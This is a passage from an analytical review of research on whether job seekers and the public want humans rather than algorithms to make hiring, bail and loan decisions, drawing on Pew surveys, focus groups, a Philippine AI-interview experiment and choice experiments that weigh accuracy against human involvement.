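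Some participants who had had bad experiences with recruiters initially expected software to be fairer. One said that an interviewer's face might drop at a candidate's age or sex, but a machine would at least be consistent. Mid-level applicants thought automation suited junior jobs, where the employer would still have ten capable people left after wrongly rejecting a few better ones. This reasoning leaves out the loss to the people rejected.

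Some applicants also saw little point in having a person check the software's assessments. A mid-level applicant called it "a waste of time" to go back over results when the recruiter could have looked at the candidates in the first place. But almost all participants wanted a person to make the final decision, with regular spot checks at earlier stages.

A study of 33 people can show which reasons job seekers give and how they understand automation, but not how common each view is. Unanimous dislike in a random sample of 33 would suggest that at most about 9% of job seekers feel otherwise, but this sample was not random. Revealing Reality chose some participants for their hostility to automation, and many had recently had a run of rejections. Participants also heard each other's answers in groups, and they couldn't be sure that software had judged any of their own applications.

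### Reviewing and deciding

A large survey can measure how common these views are. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 11,004 American adults that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, ran from 12 to 18 December 2022. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random and weights the answers to match the adult population.

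| What Pew asked about | In favour | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers using AI to review job applications | 28% | 41% | 30% |
| Employers using AI to make the final hiring decision | 7% | 71% | 22% |
| Applying for a job "that uses AI to help make hiring decisions" | 32% | 66% | not reported |

Opposition was 30 points higher when AI made the final decision than when it reviewed applications. In the third question AI only *helps*, yet 66% of people said they wouldn't want to apply. One reason may be that almost everyone answered yes or no to that question. If most of the 30% who were unsure about AI reviewing applications would say no when they had to choose, they and the 41% who opposed it would make up nearly all of the 66%. People may also be stricter about their own applications than about employers' practices in general.

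Software that reviews job applications can also decide who is rejected. Suppose it rejects 9,000 of 10,000 applicants and a manager chooses 100 of the remaining 1,000. The manager made the final decision about everyone who was hired, but the software made the final decision about the 9,000 it rejected. Someone who told Pew that AI may review applications but not decide who is hired could have imagined a recruiter looking at every file. The answers show that most Americans wanted a person to choose who gets hired, but not whether they wanted a person to consider every rejection.

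Opinions may have changed since December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT was released, when 61% of Americans had heard nothing about employers using AI in hiring. Of those, 71% said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions, compared with 58% of people who had heard a little about the practice and 52% of people who had heard a lot. Reluctance may have fallen as more people learned about it, but these figures are a poor guide to how learning about it changes people's views, because those who already knew in 2022 were more educated than the rest and may have differed in other ways.

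More recent evidence is less specific or less representative. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a February 2025 Pew report in which American workers were more worried than hopeful about AI at work, but that is a much broader question. In the paper's own survey, 1,919 American job seekers from an online panel rated AI hiring on five-point scales. On average, they were slightly doubtful that it is legitimate (2.85) but slightly inclined to apply to employers that use it (3.24). The panel is not representative of all job seekers, and people who do paid surveys online may be unusually comfortable with software.

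Staffing firms and software vendors also publish polls of candidates, but these are weak evidence because the firms sell recruitment services and may survey only people who already use them.

### Looking for a judge who sees the whole person

Pew asked people to explain in their own words why they would or wouldn't apply. Of those who wouldn't, 44% mentioned the human side of hiring or preferred a human touch. Another 10% thought the software would be badly designed, for example because it relied too much on keywords, and 3% mentioned bias. Of those who would apply, 28% expected AI to be fairer or more objective, 14% said it made no difference, and 9% expected it to be thorough and accurate.

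The largest group of answers combines two complaints. Some people think software will misjudge them because it misses something important. Others dislike being assessed by a machine even if it judges them correctly. An employer can address the first complaint, but not the second, with better software or information.

One man in his forties told Pew, "I'm not a person, just a series of keywords." He could have been complaining about disrespect or about being misjudged, but he went on to say that the software would immediately discard anyone who didn't fit its model, so he was at least partly worried about being misjudged. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon found the same worry in experiments on personnel decisions. People thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than identical decisions by a person because they assumed that the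 algorithm left out context and qualities that are hard to quantify, and so relied on less accurate information.

That expectation is sometimes right, but a recruiter who reads the same CV as the software has no extra information about the applicant unless she phones them or the form has a place to explain a gap in the CV.

Applicants also want a chance to show their personality. A bartender told Pew that the job requires being sociable and getting along with a team, and doubted that AI would detect these qualities. Participants in all four British focus groups preferred meeting employers in person, and most believed this would help them "shine through" and improve their chances. Meetings can't improve everyone's chances, because if 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, 900 will be rejected however well they all come across. Meetings help the applicants who make a better impression than their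 rivals, and that impression may have little to do with the work.

People do not, however, expect software to be worse at everything. Pew asked how AI would compare with people at four parts of hiring.

| | AI would do better | AI would do worse |
|---|---|---|
| Treating all applicants in the same way | 47% | 15% |
| Identifying well-qualified applicants | 27% | 23% |
| Seeing potential in people who don't perfectly fit the job description | 17% | 44% |
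| Judging who would work well with colleagues | 13% | 43% |

The public was about evenly divided on whether AI or people are better at identifying qualified applicants, whereas most of the focus group participants favoured people. The public's view on consistency matches the research on rules and experts. But since 47% thought AI would treat applicants more equally and 71% opposed letting it make the final decision, at least 18% of adults must have held both views.

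The hope that AI will be fairer may partly offset applicants' wish for human involvement. Pew found that 79% of Americans saw racial or ethnic bias in hiring as a problem. Of those, 53% thought that more use of AI would reduce it and 13% thought that AI would make it worse. Black adults were about twice as likely as white adults to call such bias a major problem, and somewhat less likely to say they would not apply for a job if AI helped make the hiring decision (62% against about 70%). They were also more likely than others to fear that AI would worsen the bias, so some may accept software they do not trust because they expect prejudice from a recruiter.

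### Respect, and someone to answer for the decision

Some objections would remain even if the software were never wrong. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. For tasks that seemed mechanical, such as scheduling shifts, they rated both equally fair. For hiring and performance reviews, which seemed to require human judgment, they rated the algorithm less fair, and its decisions left them feeling worse. They thought the algorithm lacked intuition, but they also found it dehumanising to be evaluated by a machine.

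Houghton, Zhai and colleagues at the University of Nottingham used a similar distinction to study university decisions in *Human-AI Decision-Making in Higher Education*. They surveyed 94 students and academic staff and held two small focus groups. Participants considered decisions made by either an expert or an AI system about admissions, course schedules, a multiple-choice exam and an essay.

Unlike Lee's participants, these participants rated the AI as fairer than the expert even in tasks that call for human judgment. They mentioned the risk that people would show favouritism, for example in admissions. But they felt less positive about the AI in tasks that call for human judgment, and there was a concern that students would feel "profoundly disrespected" if no "fellow human" ever saw their essay or application. So a student could believe that an AI had marked an essay fairly and still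 feel slighted because nobody had read it.

Only a person's attention would meet that objection, and applicants seldom know whether their applications received it. If an employer tells rejected candidates that a person made the decision, they may feel respected even if a manager only glanced at their applications. An employer that admits to using software may therefore offend applicants more than one that merely has a person approve the software's decisions.

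Applicants may also want a person involved so that someone answers for the decision. The Nottingham participants thought that people feel responsible for their mistakes, and that an AI can't be held accountable in the same way because it lacks agency. But they expected an AI's mistakes to be transparent and easy to correct, which is optimistic for many systems. The British focus groups wanted people involved partly so that rejected candidates would get personal feedback, after many had received only vague emails.

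A right to appeal could meet part of this demand. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues in which rejected borrowers cared more about the kind of review they got, and how fast it was, than about who carried it out. They also cite Lind and colleagues (1990), who found that people consider a procedure fairer if they can give their views, even when it is too late to change the decision. An appeals process could therefore satisfy people without ever correcting a mistake, so their satisfaction is not enough to judge it by.

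To ask for a human review, applicants would first have to know that they can. None of the focus group participants could recall an employer telling them about automated decisions. An agency recruiter whom Revealing Reality interviewed thought there might be a law giving candidates the right to a human review. Most participants called for more information about how employers use software, but many admitted that they probably wouldn't look for it.

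### When the person only checks

People who want a human decision don't necessarily want a human to review an AI's decision. Because of the concern about disrespect, the Nottingham researchers ran a second survey, with 75 people, and added a third option in which an expert reviewed or adjusted the AI's decision. They expected this to combine the advantages of human and AI decisions, but participants generally considered it less accurate and less trustworthy than a decision by an expert alone, and expected to be less satisfied with it. In some cases they also rated it below the AI alone.

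Houghton and colleagues suggest that participants may not have understood how a person and an AI would work together. The descriptions may also have contributed, because some said the expert "tweaked" the AI's decision, which might suggest either that the AI was wrong or that the expert was interfering with a sound result.

People who had just received a decision also did not consider it fairer when a human and an algorithm were both involved. *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, a University of Kansas press release (October 2025), describes an experiment by Rebecca Baumler and Cameron Piercy. Nearly 250 people applied for a role in an online exercise and were either accepted or rejected. The researchers attributed the decision to an algorithm, a hiring manager or a manager using an algorithm. Participants considered all three about equally fair. If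 the groups were the same size, each had only about 80 people, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

Some participants were also told that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. This made a manager seem fairer, with or without an algorithm, but it made the algorithm alone seem much less fair. Piercy attributes the drop to people not believing the claim. An employer that advertises its software's fairness to reassure applicants could therefore make them more suspicious.

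Other experiments have found that human involvement affects how people judge decisions. Wang and colleagues cite Lavanchy and colleagues (2023), who found that applicants considered fully algorithmic hiring less fair than hiring with a person involved, and Kern and colleagues (2022), who found that people preferred human-led or human-assisted decisions to fully automated ones. But in a study of lending by Yurrita and colleagues (2023), adding a human supervisor did not change how fair people thought the decision was.

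The studies may disagree partly because they gave the person different roles. A supervisor who oversees a system may never consider a particular borrower, whereas a manager who makes the final decision must look at each applicant at least briefly. The focus groups made a similar distinction. They wanted a person to decide, and some saw no use in having one recheck the software's results.

None of these findings shows how much accuracy people would give up to have a person decide. Only experiments that state error rates can measure that.

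### Applicants who could choose

People's stated views on hiring may also differ from what they do when they need a job. One American woman in her twenties told Pew she would apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions because she needed work: "It's not like I have much of a choice."

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. A recruiter interviewed applicants in the first group. An AI voice system interviewed those in the second by telephone, following the same guide. Applicants in the third group could choose between the two.

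The AI identified itself at the start of the call and explained that a human recruiter would evaluate the interview and make the decision. Applicants in all three groups then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment automated the interview but not the evaluation of applicants.

Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI. Several features of the experiment probably raised this figure, so it contradicts the surveys less than it seems to. Applicants who didn't choose within a certain time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. If half of the applicants waited for this call, and 90% of those agreed to continue with the AI, then only 66% of the people who chose without prompting chose the AI. The real proportions could be quite different,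 but some people already on the phone with an AI will continue because it is easier.

Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, gives three possible reasons for the choice. Applicants may have expected a fairer interview, a more standardised one, or a more convenient one. The AI is available at any time, which is valuable to people who are applying to several firms at once and want a quick answer. The experiment did not measure how much each reason mattered. In the firm's survey, most applicants thought AI would benefit both them and society, and those with more positive views were more likely to choose the AI. People as wary as Pew's respondents might choose differently.

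Applicants may also choose the interviewer they think will make them look better. Those who chose the AI had lower language and reasoning scores than those who chose a recruiter. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi in which an employer can learn that stronger applicants tend to choose a person, and then hold the choice of AI against a candidate. In the model, weaker applicants then do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. They gain from having a choice only if the employer ignores what they chose. A right to choose a human interviewer could therefore harm some applicants unless the employer hides the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision.

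In the group given no choice, only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to an AI. Since the firm assigned the groups at random, roughly 22% of this group would presumably have chosen a recruiter if they could. Most of those applicants seem to have put up with the AI, though some may have avoided the interview in other ways, such as by not answering the call. Accepting the AI doesn't prove that they approved of it.

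Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants interviewed by the AI, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed after a month, which suggests that recruiters had not simply lowered their standards. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the recruits interviewed by the AI were no less productive.

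A month is a short time, even in an industry with high turnover. The jobs were entry-level, and the interviews were scripted and lasted 10 to 20 minutes. The firm supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became its unpaid chief AI economist.

The improvement probably came from the AI gathering information more consistently. It covered more of the required topics on average, and applicants' answers contained more of the features that had predicted offers in interviews by recruiters. Kuncel and colleagues had recommended that people gather the information and a formula combine it. In this experiment, the AI gathered much of the information and people combined it, with good results, but the experiment didn't test whether a formula would have made better offers from the same interviews.

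Applicants had similar opinions of the two kinds of interview. They were almost equally likely to recommend the firm to a friend, although they found the conversation with the AI less natural. Fewer reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.3% compared with 6.0%). However, only 14% of the applicants invited to the survey completed it, and those who had hung up on the AI may have been among the least likely to reply.

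The experiment and the surveys conflict less than they appear to. Pew's respondents objected most to AI making the final decision, and the AI in the Philippine experiment never did. Applicants who wanted to be judged by a person could choose the AI interviewer and still have a recruiter listen to the recording. Jabarian and Henkel did not offer anyone an interview in which the AI would also decide, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 78% who chose the AI interviewer would have accepted one.

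## Whether people still want a human when it costs accuracy

Pew found that 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, but the figure doesn't show how many would still object if they knew the AI made fewer mistakes. Most job seekers in the ICO's focus groups assumed that people decide better than software. Someone who believes this expects to get a more accurate decision by asking for a person.

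Her choice depends on her beliefs about accuracy and on any value she places on a human decision for other reasons. Let *v* be that value, measured in percentage points of accuracy, and let *d* be how many points more accurate she believes the algorithm to be. She chooses the person if

v > d

Suppose she thinks a recruiter judges 80% of applicants correctly and software judges 70% correctly. Then d is −10, and she will choose the recruiter even if she would slightly prefer to have software judge her. If she learns that the software is right 80% of the time and the recruiter 65%, d is 15, and she will choose the recruiter only if a human decision is worth more than 15 points of accuracy to her. An ordinary survey records her choice but not v or d. To measure v, researchers have to state how accurate each decision-maker is, or pay people according to accuracy, and find the accuracy gap at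 which they switch between the human and the software.

### Bail and loan decisions with stated error rates

The largest test of this kind is a *choice experiment*, a survey in which respondents choose between options whose features vary at random. Bansak and Paulson (2024) surveyed 9,030 American adults between May and July 2022 for *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*. About half the respondents considered who should decide which defendants stay in jail before trial, and the rest who should decide on bank loans. Each respondent picked one decision-maker from each of ten pairs. A third of the respondents always compared a person with an algorithm, while the others compared two people or two algorithms.

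Respondents saw a table with three figures for each decision-maker. The first was the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, or of borrowers who defaulted. The other two were false positive rates, the percentages of low-risk white people and low-risk minority people who were wrongly jailed or refused a loan. Bansak and Paulson measured unfairness as the gap between those two rates, and respondents had to work out that gap themselves. The figures varied from 10% to 50% for bail and from 0% to 10% for loans.

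| For each additional percentage point in | Fall in the chance of being chosen, bail (points) | Fall in the chance of being chosen, loans (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| False positive rate, minority people | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| False positive rate, white people | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Gap between the two false positive rates | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Respondents gave the most weight to crime and defaults and the least to unfairness, whether a human or an algorithm made the decisions. In the bail scenario, closing a 20-point gap between the groups was worth no more to them than lowering both false positive rates by three points. But when the researchers asked directly which goal mattered most in bail decisions, 26% named equal false positive rates and 20% named low false positive rates. Their choices had favored low rates over equal ones, which is another reason to be cautious about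 surveys that ask people for their priorities.

When respondents compared a person with an algorithm, the performance figures for both came from the same ranges, so neither performed better on average. Respondents still chose the person more often, by 7.6 percentage points for bail (about 54% to 46%) and 4.3 points for loans (about 52% to 48%). Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But performance mattered far more, since moving the crime rate from one end of its range to the other changed a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by about 44 points.

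Bansak and Paulson calculate that most respondents would choose the algorithm over a person if its crime rate were at least 8 points lower. The break-even difference is probably less than half that. Respondents had to choose one or the other, so each point off the algorithm's crime rate raises its chance of being chosen by about 1.1 points and lowers the person's by the same amount. This narrows the person's 7.6-point lead by 2.2 points, so the lead disappears when the algorithm's crime rate is about 3.5 points lower. For loans, the same calculation gives a break-even difference of about half a point in the default rate.

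These figures may not apply to other decisions. One percentage point of defaults influenced respondents about four times as much as one point of crime, but the range of default rates was only a quarter as wide, so moving from the best rate to the worst had almost the same effect in both scenarios. The same was roughly true of the other three measures. Respondents may have judged each figure by comparing it with the others they saw rather than by the harm it represented. If so, people who saw crime rates between 20% and 30% might switch for a much smaller difference.

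The average also combines people with opposite preferences. After the ten choices, the researchers asked who does better in the real world.

| Belief about the real world | Chose the person, bail | Chose the person, loans |
|---|---|---|
| People are fairer and keep crime or defaults lower | 63% | 59% |
| Algorithms are fairer and keep crime or defaults lower | 44% | 46% |
| Each is better at one of the two | about 53% | about 53% |

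(The last row is a calculation from the other groups and the overall result.)

Respondents had been given performance figures, so their beliefs about the real world should have made no difference. They may not have fully accepted the figures, or, since they stated their beliefs after choosing, they may have been justifying a preference they already had. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it can't separate the two explanations. In the bail scenario, the advantage for the person also differed by party, at 12.7 points among Republicans and 4.5 among Democrats.

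In this experiment, either a human or an algorithm made each decision alone. The experiment therefore measures how much people object to an algorithm deciding alone, but not how much accuracy they would give up to have a human check its decisions.

### Cost, speed and the initial assignment

Bambauer and Risch, in *Worse Than Human?*, asked people to imagine a decision about themselves, whereas Bansak and Paulson's respondents chose who should decide about other people. The 3,971 usable responses to Bambauer and Risch's survey came from Americans who do small paid tasks online. Each respondent read about one of four decisions: a coffee shop's prize for its best customer, a $20,000 car loan, a place in a trial of a promising drug, or a disputed traffic fine.

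The survey randomly assigned each respondent to a human or an algorithm, described both, and asked whether the respondent wanted to switch. It described each one's record as "fairly accurate", "fairly inaccurate" or unknown. The algorithm was sometimes faster, taking two hours instead of five days, and sometimes cheaper. In the loan scenario, the interest rate was either 4% with both, or 3% with the algorithm and 5% with the human.

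| What varied | Chose the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 79% when only the algorithm was accurate | 26% when only the human was accurate |
| Cost | 62% when the algorithm was cheaper | 43% when the cost was the same |
| Speed | 57% when the algorithm was faster | 48% when the speed was the same |
| Initial assignment | 62% when it was the algorithm | 42% when it was the human |
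| Stakes | 56% for the coffee shop prize | 44% for the traffic fine |

The survey also varied whether the decision-maker could see private information, such as whether the respondent paid bills on time, but this made no significant difference.

Overall, 52% of respondents chose the algorithm, and Bambauer and Risch conclude that people are more receptive to algorithms than legal scholars assume. But the algorithm was cheaper in about half of the cases and faster in about half, while the human was never cheaper or faster. The 52% would have been lower if the survey had given the algorithm fewer advantages. When cost and speed were equal and both error rates were unknown, 65% chose the human.

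That 65% fell only slightly when respondents were told that the person and the program were equally accurate, to 60% when both were fairly accurate and 64% when both were fairly inaccurate. If people preferred a human only because they believed humans make fewer mistakes, the figure should have fallen close to 50%. This suggests that beliefs about accuracy explain only a small part of the preference. However, the survey described accuracy in words, so some respondents may still have thought that a "fairly accurate" person was better than a "fairly accurate" program.

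Some people would accept a known loss of accuracy to get a human decision. Of the respondents initially assigned to an accurate algorithm, 13% switched to an inaccurate human, even though the algorithm was often also cheaper or faster. Of those initially assigned to the inaccurate human, 28.5% stayed. Some of them may have just kept what they were assigned, so 13% is the better estimate of how many people would actively give up accuracy for a human.

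People also gave up accuracy to save money. When the costs were equal, 17% chose an inaccurate algorithm over an accurate human, compared with 34% when the algorithm was cheaper. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, Bambauer and Risch argue that society may have no reason to overrule people who make this trade, because only they bear the consequences. The argument doesn't extend to bail, where mistakes harm defendants and victims who had no say in the choice.

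The initial assignment affected people's choices about as much as cost did, although it was random and gave no information about quality. When cost and speed were equal, 48% of those assigned to the algorithm kept it, but only 28% of those assigned to the human switched to the algorithm. Many preferences were therefore weak enough for a random assignment to change them. An employer that uses software by default and offers human review on request, as UK law now allows, should expect fewer requests than if it asked every applicant to choose. Still, about half of those assigned to an equally cheap and fast algorithm switched to a human, although switching took only one answer in the survey and a real request would probably take more effort.

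Bambauer and Risch attribute the difference between the prize and the fine to the higher stakes. But respondents chose the algorithm as often for the $20,000 loan (58%) as for the prize, and in a pilot survey, respondents were no more likely to choose the human for a criminal charge than for the traffic fine. Another explanation is that the driver in the traffic scenario may want a human judge because a human might be lenient. The driver had slowed down at a stop sign without quite stopping, "in the same way that most drivers do", so an accurate decision might well go against them.

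Asking applicants how much accuracy they would give up has the same problem. Applicants want a favourable decision, which may not be the correct one. A weak candidate who expects to charm a recruiter loses nothing by choosing a less accurate decision-maker. A strong candidate whose CV looks unusual may reasonably expect a person to judge her more accurately, even if software is more accurate on average.

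The survey did include one real decision. Its software rejected respondents who failed an attention check, and they lost their payment of 50 cents. More than twenty of them asked the researchers to overrule the software. But they had already lost the payment, so appealing to a person could only help them.

### Ratings of fairness and accuracy

Neither experiment offered an algorithm with a human reviewer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, included two versions of one. They asked 1,598 Americans about three government decisions: where to send police patrols, which students to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four procedures in all three settings:

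- An official decides without an algorithm.
- An official sees the algorithm's assessment but always analyses the case as well (high human control).
- An official usually relies on the algorithm's assessment and only sometimes analyses the case (low human control).
- The algorithm decides, and no official can override it.

Participants rated each procedure from 1 to 7 for fairness and then for accuracy.

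| Procedure | Fairness, policing | Fairness, schools | Fairness, refugees | Fairness, overall | Accuracy, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| High human control | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Low human control | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People rated high human control highest for both fairness and accuracy. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that the difference in perceived accuracy explained a considerable part of why people rated it fairer than the official alone. People seem to have liked it partly because they expected two assessments to produce fewer mistakes than one. Research on overrides suggests that this expectation is often wrong when the algorithm is more accurate than the person.

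Participants considered the algorithm deciding alone significantly less fair than the official, but about as accurate, with a difference small enough to be chance. This is evidence that people value human involvement for reasons other than accuracy, but it is not conclusive. Participants rated accuracy immediately after fairness, so the first answer may have influenced the second. The description also stressed that nobody could override the algorithm, and some participants may have objected to that rather than to the algorithm making the first decision.

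All four procedures scored above the midpoint of the scale, and the highest and lowest overall fairness ratings were only 0.56 points apart. In policing, participants considered an official alone no fairer than an algorithm alone. Participants also lost nothing by rating human control highly, so the ratings show which procedures people like and some of the reasons, but not how much accuracy they would give up.

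People rated decisions with low human control about as fair as decisions an official made without an algorithm. Under low human control, the official usually accepted the algorithm's assessment without analysing the case, and so would rarely have noticed an error. An institution could therefore satisfy the public with a reviewer who does little to correct the algorithm.

In *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on trust in police decisions, 642 participants read about a decision made by a person or an algorithm and were told whether it had succeeded or failed. The decision concerned either an individual or an area. On a scale where 0 is about average, trust was 0.16 for human decisions and −0.16 for algorithmic ones. The outcome made a larger difference, with trust at 0.23 after a success and about −0.23 after a failure.

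Nearly all of the difference between trust in people and trust in algorithms came from decisions about areas. In those decisions, participants trusted an algorithm that had succeeded (−0.19) no more than a person who had failed (−0.04). They trusted the two almost equally in decisions about individuals, where an objection to being treated as a number might seem most natural. However, participants knew only that one decision had succeeded, not the algorithm's error rate, so they could still have believed that it had been lucky.

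People's ratings may also differ from their choices. In an experiment by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan, *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60% of participants chose an algorithm rather than a person to redistribute income, but participants rated the decisions more favourably when a person had made them. A survey of how fair people found the decisions would therefore have suggested that they wanted a human.

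### When people can change the output themselves

So far, the question has been whether people want someone else to review an algorithm's decisions. A recruiter who wants the power to override software wants control over her own decisions, and she might want it even if she had no objection to algorithms. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether such control makes people more willing to use an algorithm and how it affects accuracy.

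The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had scored on a maths test. The scores were percentile ranks, so a score of 70 meant the student had done better than about 70% of those tested. For each of 20 students, participants saw nine facts, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. Before each group of five students, they chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had selected predictions so that the model's and the person's differed by no more than two percentiles, and told participants that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

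The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to a group whose chosen predictions took effect automatically. The other 184 could change the predictions before they took effect. Participants received no feedback on their accuracy. One of their 20 predictions, picked at random, determined their bonus. The bonus was 15 Swiss francs if that prediction was within five percentiles of the truth, and 3 francs less for each further five percentiles.

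| | Predictions took effect automatically | Participants could adjust them |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm | 66% | about 73% |
| Average error (percentiles) | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in the predictions (0 to 100) | 41 | 48 |

Participants preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate person even when they could not adjust the algorithm's predictions (p < 0.0001). Being able to adjust them raised the share who chose the algorithm by 7 percentage points (p = 0.01). It also made participants more confident (p = 0.008) and less accurate (p = 0.04).

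Control may not account for all of the 7 points. Participants who could adjust the predictions knew they had only a 60% chance of getting the source they chose. The researchers designed it this way to test whether people were better at correcting a source they had chosen, and found no clear evidence that they were. But the choice therefore mattered less for these participants than for the other group, which might have affected how they chose.

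The loss of accuracy was small. An extra 0.6 percentiles of error would reduce the bonus by about a third of a franc, when the average bonus was 6.10 francs. Participants adjusted 63% of the predictions, but they adjusted the least accurate ones slightly less often than the others (60% against 64%) and by smaller amounts. This is unsurprising, because they had the same nine facts as the model and no other information that could have revealed its largest errors. Participants also made smaller changes to the algorithm's predictions than to the other person's, which Sele and Chugunova interpret as automation bias.

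Participants' general opinions favoured human control more than its effect on accuracy would justify. When asked whether a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Sele and Chugunova suggest that participants either didn't realise monitoring could reduce accuracy or thought it was worth the loss. The experiment can't show which, because nobody had to choose between keeping control and earning a larger expected bonus. Participants who had control were more confident, which fits the first explanation, since they evidently didn't think their adjustments were making the predictions worse.

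*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) also found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. Sele and Chugunova adapted their prediction task from this earlier experiment. People who turned down the algorithm in the earlier experiment had to rely on their own forecasts, whereas those in Zurich got predictions from another source that was just as accurate as the algorithm.

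The alternative determines whether giving people control is worth its cost. In the hiring example, the recruiter is right 65% of the time alone, the software 80%, and the recruiter with the software 76%. Letting her override it costs four points if she would otherwise have accepted its recommendations, but gains 11 points if she would otherwise have refused to use it. Suppose a share *s* of an employer's recruiters would refuse software they couldn't override, and all would use it if they could. Allowing overrides then raises average accuracy if

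76 > 80(1 − s) + 65s

This is true when s is more than about 27%. In the Zurich experiment, higher uptake couldn't improve accuracy, because the human predictions were as good as the algorithm's.

An employer can avoid this loss of accuracy by requiring its recruiters to use the software, although they may resent it. If even slight control makes people willing to use an algorithm, the employer could instead let recruiters change scores by only a few points. This would limit the harm from bad adjustments, but would also prevent a recruiter from making a large correction when she knows something decisive.

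### Mistaken beliefs or a real preference

If people want a human only because they overestimate human accuracy, they should change their minds once they learn the error rates. If they value human involvement for its own sake, they should still want it, at least until it reduces accuracy too much. The experiments partly support both explanations.

Many people who ask for human review may want accurate decisions but be mistaken about how to get them. The evidence for this is that people's choices respond strongly to information about performance, and that those who think algorithms do better in the real world tend to choose them. Beliefs about performance also help explain why an official who always checks the algorithm's assessment seems fairer than one who decides alone.

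But a mistaken belief doesn't easily explain why at least 60% of Bambauer and Risch's respondents chose a human who was no more accurate, faster or cheaper than the algorithm. It also doesn't explain why Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants considered an algorithm less fair than an official they believed was about as accurate. A wish to be treated with respect, or to have someone answer for the decision, could explain both results.

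People may also accept the average error rates but think their own case is different. Suppose software is right about 80% of applicants and a recruiter about 75%, but the recruiter is more accurate than the software for people who have taken several years off work. An applicant who has done so could choose the recruiter without giving up any accuracy in her own case. Many people may believe they are exceptions like this, and only some of them can be right. Telling them the average error rates doesn't correct the belief, so those who still prefer a human don't necessarily value human involvement in itself. This matters less in Bansak and Paulson's experiment, where respondents were choosing for others. Their preference for a human was weaker than in the other survey, but the two surveys differed in too many other ways to attribute this to whom respondents were choosing for.

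The results suggest that most people place some value on a human decision but would give it up for a moderate gain in accuracy. In the bail scenario, people would probably have chosen the algorithm half of the time if its crime rate had been about 3.5 points lower than the human's. A minority cares much more, including the 13% who switched from an accurate algorithm to an inaccurate human. These estimates come from hypothetical choices by Americans who take online surveys. Bansak and Paulson finished their survey a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so people's beliefs about what algorithms can do may have changed since.

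None of these experiments asked real applicants to accept a stated loss of accuracy in return for human review. In the Philippine experiment, applicants chose only who interviewed them, and nobody told them how often each kind of interview led to mistakes. A more direct test would be to tell applicants how often decisions are wrong with and without a human reviewer, and let them choose which procedure decides their application. The employer would first need to know both error rates, and because of the selective labels problem, few employers do.
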